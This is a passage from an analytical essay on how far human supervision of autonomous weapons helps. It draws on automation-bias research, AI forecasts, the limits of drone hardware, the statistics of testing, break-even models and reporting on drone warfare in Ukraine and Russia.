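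The results on training are mixed. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, but some still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six cases with help from a language model. Those given only correct advice scored 85 per cent, while those given wrong advice in half of the cases scored 73 per cent. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so training may have reduced the effect of wrong advice, but it did not eliminate it. Skitka's group found that people made fewer errors when they were held responsible for their accuracy, which gives some practical support to the demand that a named person answer for each attack.

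Kania recommends specialised careers for operators and several independent ways of checking what a system reports. An independent check helps because it does not depend on the reviewer's mood or workload. Palantir has moved towards this since Minab. Keating reports that Maven now rechecks its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could prevent another strike based on an old label. It could also lead staff to trust Maven more and check less, and if CNN's sources are right, some staff had already ignored its alerts.

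Extra time is the easiest remedy for planned attacks on fixed targets, and some proposals would require a minimum period. A crew with one minute to decide whether a missile is heading for them can't have extra time. Supervisors of a weapon that fires by itself are in an even worse position. If it fires every ten seconds and they need two minutes to realise something is wrong, it will have fired twelve times before they stop it. With such weapons, people have to make most of the judgements before anyone switches the system on.

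Armies could measure how often their supervisors catch errors. Airport security services insert false images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. An army could similarly add known errors to its target lists, such as schools still labelled as military sites or friendly aircraft that the computer has misclassified, and remove them before anyone could fire. The share that reviewers caught, at the pace and workload of a real campaign, would be far better evidence of human control than a rule that a person must approve each strike.

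## How long the advantage might last, and how its end could be shown

A human supervisor can improve a weapon's decisions only while people are better than the weapon at something that matters. In 2017 Cummings predicted that drones were "still several years away" from being able to decide whether a specific target, such as a particular lorry carrying particular people, met the criteria for an attack. She predicted that machines would take "many years" to match human intelligence in very uncertain settings, like the confusion of battle.

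Nine years later, some weapons do choose their own targets, but they look for kinds of object rather than individuals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes how investigators think the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July worked. An operator set a drone's course for a petrol station, and on arrival the drone searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drones had no antennas, so nobody could have approved the final choice. Such weapons are still experimental. In attacks that use machine vision on a large scale, an operator picks the target and the software only locks on to it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that also chose its own target, using a map that people had drawn.

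The first forecast has come true for propane tanks, which drones at the front now look for, but not, on the public evidence, for the lorry. The second is harder to judge, because Cummings didn't name a test that would settle it. AI models in data centres now prove theorems, and the best beat a typical person at games nobody has played before, but there is no comparable public result from a battlefield. She expected machines to identify individual targets well before they could reason about unfamiliar problems, and the order has been closer to the reverse.

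She was right about where the parts would come from. She had warned that commercial technology was overtaking military technology, and the computer in the Russian drones was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Ukrainian intelligence found the same computer in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, long after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia.

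### What forecasters expect now

Most recent forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, did worse than AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

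But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now. Performance on tests has improved much faster than the wider world has changed, and the same could happen with weapons.

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

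Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent.

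The group's forecasts have changed a good deal. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of their scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Within a year, the group's forecasts were therefore too early and then too late, which is a reason to treat 2027 as a serious possibility but not as a date to plan around. Others expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030.

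Sceptics dispute both the speed-up and what would follow from it. Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that Anthropic's researchers were probably also running more experiments on more computers, which could explain much of the acceleration. He also doubts what staff said about their own productivity. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a similar question imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster.

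Tadepalli's other objection matters more for weapons. Even an AI that is superhuman at AI research might not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else, because other fields need data that nobody can collect inside an AI company. He calls this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to be sure. Combat fits the description well, because armies get little reliable feedback on whom their weapons have killed.

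### From the data centre to the drone

A small drone can't carry the best models. It has room for a computer like the Jetson, which must share a battery with the motors. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026), Azimi, Farahani and colleagues tested a tiny model, with 256 million parameters, that can answer questions about pictures. Each answer took 2.76 seconds on a Jetson and 0.72 seconds on a server. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) measured larger models on a power-limited graphics chip, which is faster than a Jetson. One with 11 billion parameters took 31 seconds.

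Recognising familiar objects takes far less computing. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processed 24 pictures a second on the smallest Jetson Orin while using 11.4 watts. For a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the delays work out as follows:

| Software | Computer | Time per picture | Distance flown meanwhile |
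|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for familiar objects | Small Jetson | 0.04 seconds | 1 metre |
| Question-answering model, 256 million numbers | Jetson | 2.8 seconds | 77 metres |
| Question-answering model, 1.8 billion numbers | Power-limited graphics chip | 2.3 seconds | 64 metres |
| Question-answering model, 11 billion numbers | Power-limited graphics chip | 31 seconds | 860 metres |

A drone can therefore find a tank in time to hit it, but it barely has time to check the scene for anything unusual. This is a safety problem because the slower software is the kind that might notice children climbing onto the tank. Engineers can shrink a large model to make it faster, but *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) describes stable control after heavy shrinking as an unsolved problem for models that control a robot directly.

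This gap is closing quickly. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers tune small models to do well on tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

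These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a small drone would take to match the best model. The gaming card draws up to 575 watts, about 40 times the 15-watt limit of the smallest Jetson. If the power needed for a given performance fell as fast as the price, a 40-fold reduction would take between 1.6 and 2.3 years. Adding Epoch AI's lag gives a total delay of roughly two to three years. The true delay is probably longer, because prices also fall through competition and because the tests behind both figures mostly involve text rather than video. But superhuman AI researchers, if they arrive, might find ways to shorten it. The delay could also be much shorter for a warship, which has room and power for a rack of servers.

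People aren't improving nearly this fast, so a weapon can overtake a soldier by reaching the level at which the best models passed people, even if it still lags behind those models.

Computing power is only one obstacle. A drone could use a large model running elsewhere over a radio link, but in the mobile network recording that Azimi and colleagues used for their tests, the connection sometimes dropped to zero even without jamming. Armies are getting round this by making drones that need no radio link. The Russian drones used stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a report by a Ukrainian news agency, describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming, but says the AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming. The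 cable limits the drone's range, but it also keeps a person in control.

Cummings also blamed poor sensors, which better software does less to fix. If smoke hides a face, no model can recognise it, but neither can a drone operator watching the same video.

Certification used to be very slow. Cummings described the American armed forces as preferring aircraft with pilots. The US Navy's X-47 was built to become an autonomous bomber but ended up with a planned role as a refuelling tanker. War has quickened the pace. In August, the Ukrainian news site ForUA reported that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones with AI. Troops could choose from 46 such products on a government marketplace, and the Defence Ministry wanted machine vision on every drone at the front. An army can also field autonomous weapons sooner by hardly testing them first, and Russia has been trying out its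 autonomous drones on a city since May.

The shortage of data on rare events is the obstacle that shows the least sign of progress. Armies have plenty of video, and by late 2024 one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of it from drone crews. But most of it shows ordinary flights and attacks, and nobody has confirmed who was in many of the vehicles. Simulators can generate any number of rare events, but only of kinds that someone has already thought of.

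### Surprises that an enemy chooses

In peaceful settings, surprises become rarer as data grows. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next event being of a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a fleet of driverless cars has recorded 100,000 odd events, and 50 kinds of event appear only once, the next odd event has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being new. That chance will be smaller after another few years of driving.

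The rule works because the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones. An enemy breaks that condition on purpose. Suppose a weapon meets many different conditions, that condition i makes up a share wᵢ of normal use, and that the weapon fails in it with probability fᵢ. Nature produces an average failure rate of

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

An enemy who knows the weapon well can instead create the condition with the highest f. In an invented example, a weapon fails 0.1 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 90 per cent of the time when a certain kind of netting covers a vehicle. If only one vehicle in 10,000 has such netting, the average failure rate is about 0.11 per cent, and the test results look excellent. Once the enemy discovers the weakness and buys enough netting, the rate rises to 90 per cent. More data from before the discovery would hardly have helped, because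 the netting was rare until the enemy had a reason to use it.

How easily an enemy finds the weakness depends partly on what it can capture. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode over Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that the computer in one drone was unencrypted. Experts could examine its terrain pictures and code showing which kinds of object it would attack. With a working copy of the recogniser, a defender could test thousands of disguises against it in an afternoon, though encryption would make this harder. An army can question a captured soldier, but it can't copy him to run the same tests.

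An enemy's ability to create surprises is still limited. The enemy has to find a weakness, easily create the conditions that expose it, and exploit it before the other side reacts. Some weaknesses appear only in certain weather, which the enemy can't control. A sufficiently capable model might also have few easily exploited weaknesses left, although the Go program KataGo still had some even after retraining. Soldiers have weaknesses too, which enemies have long exploited with ambushes and false surrenders.

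### Retraining a fleet

Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that machines don't need to foresee every trick if they recover from each one quickly. When engineers fix a recogniser, they can copy the new version to every drone in the fleet overnight. To prepare soldiers for a new trick, an army has to write the lesson down and teach it to each unit, and it loses much of that knowledge when experienced soldiers die or go home.

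This is a strong argument, because the uniformity that makes a fleet's failures correlated also lets every machine receive the same correction. Its weakness is the work needed before a correction can be copied. Somebody must notice that the weapon is failing, find out why, collect examples, retrain the recogniser and check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. A drone with no radio link sends back no record of what it saw, so an army that removes the link to defeat jamming also loses much of the data it needs for retraining. The first correction may not work either. Waymo's cars went on passing stopped school buses after an update meant to fix the problem.

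How quickly an army needs to correct its weapons depends on how quickly the enemy finds new tricks. If the enemy finds one every 30 days and the army needs 10 days to correct the fleet, the weapons are vulnerable for about a third of the time. If correction takes more than 30 days, the enemy finds the next trick before the army has dealt with the last one. Soldiers can respond within minutes, since a patrol that has seen a false surrender can warn the others by radio, but they don't always understand what they have seen. Whether soldiers or machines adapt faster has to be measured, and the answer could well differ between a jamming signal, which a machine can analyse in seconds, and a new way of disguising fighters as farmers.

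### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the gap does close. An army would still need to know that it had. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

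p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They need 30,000 clean trials to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, they can be that confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 630.

An army could run enough trials to test for everyday mistakes. In the earlier invented example, people chose the wrong target 2 per cent of the time, so 150 trials without an error would be enough to show that a machine did better. The shared fault, which struck one campaign in 100 and ruined all 1,000 attacks, is much harder to test for. A thousand attacks by copies of the same program under the same conditions count as a single trial of that risk, because the fault affects either all of them or none. To show that it strikes fewer than one campaign in 100, an army would need about 300 campaigns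 without it, a record no army will ever have.

The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Let u be the share of real attacks that take place in conditions unlike any tested, and q the unknown failure rate there. The overall rate is

(1 − u)p + uq

If p is 1 in 1,000 and u is 5 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to just over 5 per cent, depending on q. Running 3 million more trials of the same kind would reduce p almost to nothing but leave the upper figure at 5 per cent. Simulated trials are cheap but have the same limit. A million simulated attacks on the same few streets, with the cars in different places, may contain only a few dozen meaningfully different situations.

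Retraining lets machines adapt quickly, but it also makes their reliability harder to prove. Each new version is strictly a new weapon, so its count of trials without failure starts again from zero. At 50 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 60 days. An army that corrects its recogniser every 10 days to keep ahead of the enemy will never finish testing the version it is using. Small changes to a trained system can have effects in unexpected places, so the army cannot assume that most of the old evidence still applies.

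### What would count as evidence

No single test could show that people had lost their advantage, but several together could make a good case. The tests would have to cover the weapon as an army would use it, with its own camera and small computer and a jammed link, so a result from a model in a data centre wouldn't count. Trained soldiers would face the same cases under the same time limits, some watching the drone's video and others on the spot. The score would need to count legitimate targets missed as well as wrongful attacks, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would get the best score.

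The test would need two kinds of case. Thousands of ordinary cases would show whether the soldiers or the machine made fewer everyday mistakes. An independent team would also devise a smaller set of surprises and keep them secret from both the manufacturer and the soldiers, as DARPA did in its SAIL-ON programme. Neither soldiers nor machines handle every surprise, so the 3/n rule is little use here and testers would compare scores instead. With 100 surprises, a score of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points, and with 400 the margin is about 4.5. Telling a slightly better machine from a slightly worse one would therefore take hundreds of new surprises, and testers couldn't reuse them because they would no longer be secret.

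Then the army should pay people to beat the weapon. It could give them a copy, as if they had captured it, with a realistic budget and several months, and have them use the same resources against a group of soldiers. It should measure how long they take to find a trick that works repeatedly, how much harm the trick does before anyone notices, and how long the weapon and the soldiers each take to recover. If the weapon held out longer and recovered sooner than the soldiers, in several rounds with different opponents, that would be direct evidence against Lindsay's view that an intelligent enemy will always keep machines dependent on people.

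Armies could also carry the weapon's software on real operations without letting it fire. The software would record what it would have attacked, and investigators would compare that with what the crews did and with what later turned out to be true. This is the only one of these tests that includes surprises from a real enemy. Crews make mistakes too, so agreement with them would prove little. Investigators would learn most from cases where the software and the crew disagreed and somebody can establish which was right. But the enemy would have no reason to devise tricks against a weapon that wasn't shooting, so a weapon that did well in this test could still perform badly once it was allowed to fire.

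If a machine did at least as well as soldiers in all of these tests, and kept doing so after updates and against new opponents, the human advantage would have ended in the setting tested. Results from the open sea wouldn't carry over to a town. The risk of a rare fault shared by every copy would also remain, because none of these tests could supply the 300 campaigns needed to measure it.

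## How much autonomy the comparison supports

Software that recognises targets well on the open sea may do badly in a town, so no single answer to whether people or machines should choose targets will suit every mission. For each mission, a military has to consider how often the weapon will meet a situation nobody foresaw, how much harm a mistake there would do, and what the military would lose by waiting for a person to decide.

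### The break-even point

Suppose a machine acting alone makes the wrong choice in 1 per cent of familiar cases and 30 per cent of unforeseen ones. With a person supervising it, the same machine errs in 3 per cent of familiar cases, because people sometimes overrule a correct decision, but in only 10 per cent of unforeseen ones. These numbers are invented. If u is the share of cases that are unforeseen, the overall error rates in per cent are

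machine alone: 1 × (1 − u) + 30u = 1 + 29u

with a supervisor: 3 × (1 − u) + 10u = 3 + 7u

The two are equal when 22u = 2, so the machine alone does better if fewer than about 9 per cent of cases are unforeseen.

Suppose that waiting for the supervisor also loses 5 per cent of engagements, because the target escapes or the radio link fails, and that each loss is as bad as an error. The second line becomes 8 + 7u, and the limit rises to about 32 per cent. Suppose instead that waiting loses no engagements, but errors in unforeseen cases matter ten times as much as errors in familiar ones, as they might if errors in familiar cases mostly waste ammunition and errors in unforeseen cases mostly kill civilians. The limit then falls to about 1 per cent.

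The general rule is that the machine alone does better when

u < (a + d) / (a + kb)

Here a is the machine's lead over the supervised system in familiar cases (2 percentage points), and b is its shortfall in unforeseen ones (20 percentage points). The loss from waiting is d, and k is how much more an error matters in an unforeseen case than in a familiar one.

| Cost of waiting (d) | Weight of an unforeseen error (k) | The machine alone does better if unforeseen cases are below |
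|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 32% |
| 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% |

The limit rises from 1 per cent to 100 per cent even though neither the machine nor the supervisor has become more accurate. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about how much autonomy to give a weapon, because one is thinking of missiles and the other of a market street.

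The rule can also mislead if the supervisor nearly always defers to the machine. The supervised system might then err in 25 per cent of unforeseen cases, which would raise the limit from 9 to 29 per cent. That would be a reason to improve the supervision before giving it up. Nobody knows u in advance, and an enemy can raise it on purpose, so an army should give up supervision only if its estimate of u is well below the limit.

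### Defending a ship against missiles

The case for autonomy is strongest for a warship under missile attack on the open sea. A missile covers its last ten kilometres in half a minute, so a crew that takes ten seconds to approve a shot has used a third of that time. In the example, once waiting for a person's approval loses 20 per cent of engagements, the machine does at least as well as the person, whatever the share of unforeseen cases. A missile that gets through can also sink the ship, which is far worse than a wasted shot. Defense One reported in 2015 that at least 30 countries already had human-supervised defences that could fire by themselves to protect ships, bases and cities.

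The argument covers only targets that leave a person no time to decide. Airliners don't fly just above the sea towards a warship, so a gun that fires only at objects doing so is very unlikely to hit one. The captain of the *Vincennes* had several minutes to decide about an aircraft at 12,000 feet, long enough to ask another ship's crew what they saw. If the permitted class of target is too wide, a weapon can shoot down friendly aircraft, as a Patriot battery did with a British Tornado in 2003.

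Such a mistake can also lead an army to stop using the weapon. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, reports that after the Patriot system shot down a second friendly aircraft, the American military in effect took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

Shooting at drones carries less risk because nobody is aboard. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that since November, Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's defence ministry says it can automate up to 95 per cent of an interception, with the operator only designating the target.

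Defenders can expect the enemy to bring in new weapons, but they can sometimes adapt quickly. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and then they update every station remotely.

### The last seconds of a drone's flight

In Ukraine, autonomy mostly begins after a person has chosen the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this last-mile navigation. The drone flies the final approach itself once it is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed the target.

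The main reason is jamming. Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals for 200 to 300 metres around it, so a piloted drone loses its link just before it would hit. With last-mile navigation, the pilot marks the target from outside the jammed area.

CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, a widely used system. The pilot flies towards the target while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link begins to fail, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the interference. When the pilot finds a target and locks on, the software follows the chosen point and steers the drone into it. The pilot can still adjust the aim slightly while the link lasts.

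Machines have an advantage here even without jamming. The video and control signals can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. A computer on the drone doesn't have this lag. The hardware is also cheap. *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) puts the price of the simplest module from one Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law, at $150.

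People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are estimates from people who use or sell the systems. Very skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50 per cent of the time without it, so they have less to gain.

Use of AI-guided drones has grown fast. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, an American-made drone, in three months. Most of the strikes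 used AI guidance and targeting.

Long-range drones have changed in the same way. CSIS found in 2025 that operators of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine sends against Russian oil refineries, still steered most of the final approach by hand. A year later, Ukraine's defence ministry described long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control on the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

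The failures are harder to count. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on rough ground. The Strategist reports that some early systems did not work well. The head of The Fourth Law wants standard tests for these systems, like those for language models. Without them, nobody can tell which systems account for the high success rates.

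Even so, this is the form of autonomy that the evidence supports best after missile defence. A person has already decided what to attack, and the machine is doing what Cummings would call a skill. The remaining risk is that something changes after the drone locks on. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, locks on from a kilometre away and can fly by itself for up to three kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, one kilometre takes 36 seconds and three take nearly two minutes. Children could climb onto a lorry in that time, and nobody can call the drone off if the link has gone.

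The software may also affect which target the drone hits. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he says would have been impossible without the extra guidance. He explains that the system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, so it can adjust a rough mark to fit the car. This helps when there is one car, but when there are two, the software may be choosing which one to hit.

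Autonomy is also only one answer to jamming. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a trailing cable, rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses. Pilots also change frequencies. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023 but later spread over a far wider range, which jammers along the front could not fully cover. Where one of these methods works, the pilot can watch until impact, and the army has less reason to hand control to the drone for the last two minutes.

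### Hunting vehicles in a cleared area

The next step would be to let the drone find the vehicle as well. Ukraine comes close to this on the supply roads behind the Russian front. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes Hornet drones that cost about $5,000 and attack fuel tankers and supply lorries. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says the drones usually fly along the roads at about 200 metres, identify a target and attack almost silently.

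People still choose the Hornet's targets, a Ukrainian drone analyst said in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. He said the drone keeps in touch with its operator by satellite, and the target lock finishes the attack if the signal drops in a steep dive. But Rozouvan describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The same company's Bumblebee drone can work with or without a pilot, according to *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. An army could probably let such drones choose their own targets without rebuilding them.

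Whether it should do so depends mostly on what "cleared" means. In a strip of front line that every civilian has left, a drone that attacks only tanks and rocket launchers will rarely encounter anything its designers didn't expect, and its most common mistake will be wasting $5,000 on a decoy. The share of unforeseen cases there might well be under the 9 per cent limit. Occupied towns and highways are different, because civilians live and drive there. ZIR's software has separate categories for civilian cars, minivans and lorries, but these categories can't distinguish a van carrying ammunition from one carrying a family.

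An area can also stop resembling the training data. In 2022 a Ukrainian team used footage from fixed cameras beside main roads to train software to recognise Russian equipment. The software became much less useful after the Russians retreated from the north and mostly stopped driving freely along roads. The team had to start again with drone video, which showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes.

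Ukraine's current software detects about 70 per cent of enemy hardware in drone video, taking around 2.2 seconds, according to the head of the defence ministry's AI centre. That is useful for an army that wants to find more targets, but the detection rate doesn't show how often the software mistakes something harmless for a target. An army would need to know that before letting a drone attack alone.

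There is also usually time for an operator to check the target. A lorry on a long road will usually still be in view after a twenty-second check, and Hornets have a satellite link. The comparison therefore supports autonomy against unmistakably military vehicles in an area that people have recently checked and where no link is available. For ordinary lorries and vans, it supports asking the operator.

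### Attacking people in a town

In a town, all the conditions favour leaving decisions to humans. Unforeseen situations are common because a single street can contain a funeral, a water queue and a man carrying a length of pipe. A mistake kills somebody, while holding fire usually does little harm when no soldier is in immediate danger. If errors in unforeseen cases count ten times as much as other errors, the machine would be the better choice only if fewer than one case in a hundred were unforeseen.

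Towns make even simple tasks harder. CSIS reports that dense buildings in eastern Ukraine often confuse well-trained operators as well as advanced sensors and software. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July did not reach its target because, The Insider reports, it failed to get round a building beside a petrol station.

People also make mistakes in towns, and machines can reduce them. An image-recognition system could block a strike when it detects a child or when a recent picture no longer matches the target file. This requires much less confidence in the machine than letting it choose whom to kill, because a false alarm only delays an attack. The case for letting it choose is very weak on present evidence, and would remain so even if the machine became somewhat more accurate than a soldier at ordinary recognition.

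### Limits between full autonomy and approval of every shot

Engineers and commanders have several options between a weapon that selects targets without restriction and one that needs human approval before every shot. Each of these intermediate options depends on a person or a machine detecting that conditions have changed.

Limits on area, time and target type depend on people noticing it beforehand. A commander checks a place, decides what is likely to be there and lets the weapon search it briefly. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one arriving during a search of t hours is

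1 − e^(−t/10)

That is about 5 per cent for half an hour and 39 per cent for five hours. A short search therefore protects civilians even if the weapon can't recognise anything unusual. Restricting the weapon to a narrow type of target helps in the same way, and may also improve recognition. The Ukrainian team found that small models trained for a particular kind of footage were much more accurate than one model for all footage. But these limits don't protect against surprises that occur within them, such as refugees sheltering behind a captured tank.

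CNAS gives an example from cyberwarfare of why such limits should be built into the weapon. Stuxnet, a program written to wreck Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards kept it from doing damage there. It acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment and stopped spreading after a set date, and neither limit required anyone to be in contact with it. NotPetya, a Russian program aimed at Ukraine, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage around the world.

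A weapon that holds fire when an input looks unfamiliar relies entirely on its own anomaly detector. Suppose the detector in the break-even example catches half the unforeseen cases, whether the machine would have got them right or wrong, and never raises a false alarm. The machine's errors in unforeseen cases fall from 30 to 15 per cent. If holding fire does no harm, as may be true for a hunting drone, the safeguard makes the weapon safer and the limit rises from 9 to 29 per cent. If holding fire is as bad as an error, as it may be for a ship's missile defence, the safeguard makes the weapon worse, because it now fails in 65 per cent of unforeseen cases and the limit drops to 3.5 per cent.

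An enemy can also exploit it. No detector is guaranteed to catch disguises that look close to normal, and an enemy that learns the weapon spares strange objects has a reason to make its lorries look strange. An army that wants to spare civilians should probably accept this weakness, but it will be under pressure to lower the detector's sensitivity.

A fallback for a lost link is much simpler to trigger, because a drone can measure its signal strength, but deciding what the drone should do next is hard. If it turns back, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it looks for its own target, jamming turns a supervised weapon into an autonomous one at a time and place nobody chose. Letting it finish an attack that a person has approved, but not begin another, partly avoids both problems. This assumes that nothing important changes between target lock and impact, so the permission should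 expire quickly. A remote off switch is a useful addition, but according to Defense One, it works only if the link survives and the software still responds.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of autonomy have a strong argument against all these limits. They argue that the enemy may not adopt them, and that an army whose weapons wait for human decisions will then lose to one whose weapons don't, however carefully the first army has worked out its error rates. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told The Strategist that in modern war "the advantage goes to whoever makes decisions faster". Russia may already be moving towards autonomous weapons. *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, from the AI Policy Podcast, discusses Bondar's finding that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

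CNAS explains how this could spiral until nobody can supervise the machines, even if no government wants that outcome. One side sends swarms of drones too large for people to track, and the other automates its defence to cope. Each side then hands more of the work to machines, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets.

The argument depends on d being large in the formula, which is true only where the human decision takes up much of the available time. Ten seconds is a third of the time a ship has, but twenty seconds of approval adds only about half of one per cent to a drone's hour-long flight to a supply road. An army can also automate the slow parts, such as searching video and steering, and leave the decision to a person. In the Ukrainian interceptions, the person does a small but most important part of the work.

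The number of drones puts more pressure on human approval than speed does. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy. A Ukrainian manufacturer told 24 Канал's source that autonomy lets one operator control more drones, which helps to offset Russia's larger forces. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every two minutes and a careful check takes 20 seconds. One operator can then handle at most six drones. With ten drones, requests pile up, and the operator must either check less carefully or let targets go. Better filtering or more operators would help, but an army short of soldiers may well drop the check.

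Attacking faster also leads to more mistakes. In another invented example, a supervised force makes 20 attacks an hour and gets 3 per cent wrong, while an autonomous one makes 100 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The autonomous force hits about five times as many correct targets and more than eight times as many wrong ones. A general might accept that in open desert. If the weapons share a fault, the faster force will also do more damage before anyone notices.

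The danger is greatest when two automated forces face each other in a crisis. Suppose each side has programmed its weapons to return fire, and one system misidentifies a flare as a missile. It fires, the other side's system fires back, and the return fire seems to confirm the original error. If each response takes five seconds, there can be twelve in the first minute, while an officer is still finding out what is happening. Scharre, writing in Defense One, calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. It has never happened, so nobody can say how likely it is. But if people decided whether to return fire, they would at least have time to ask whether the other side meant to start a war.

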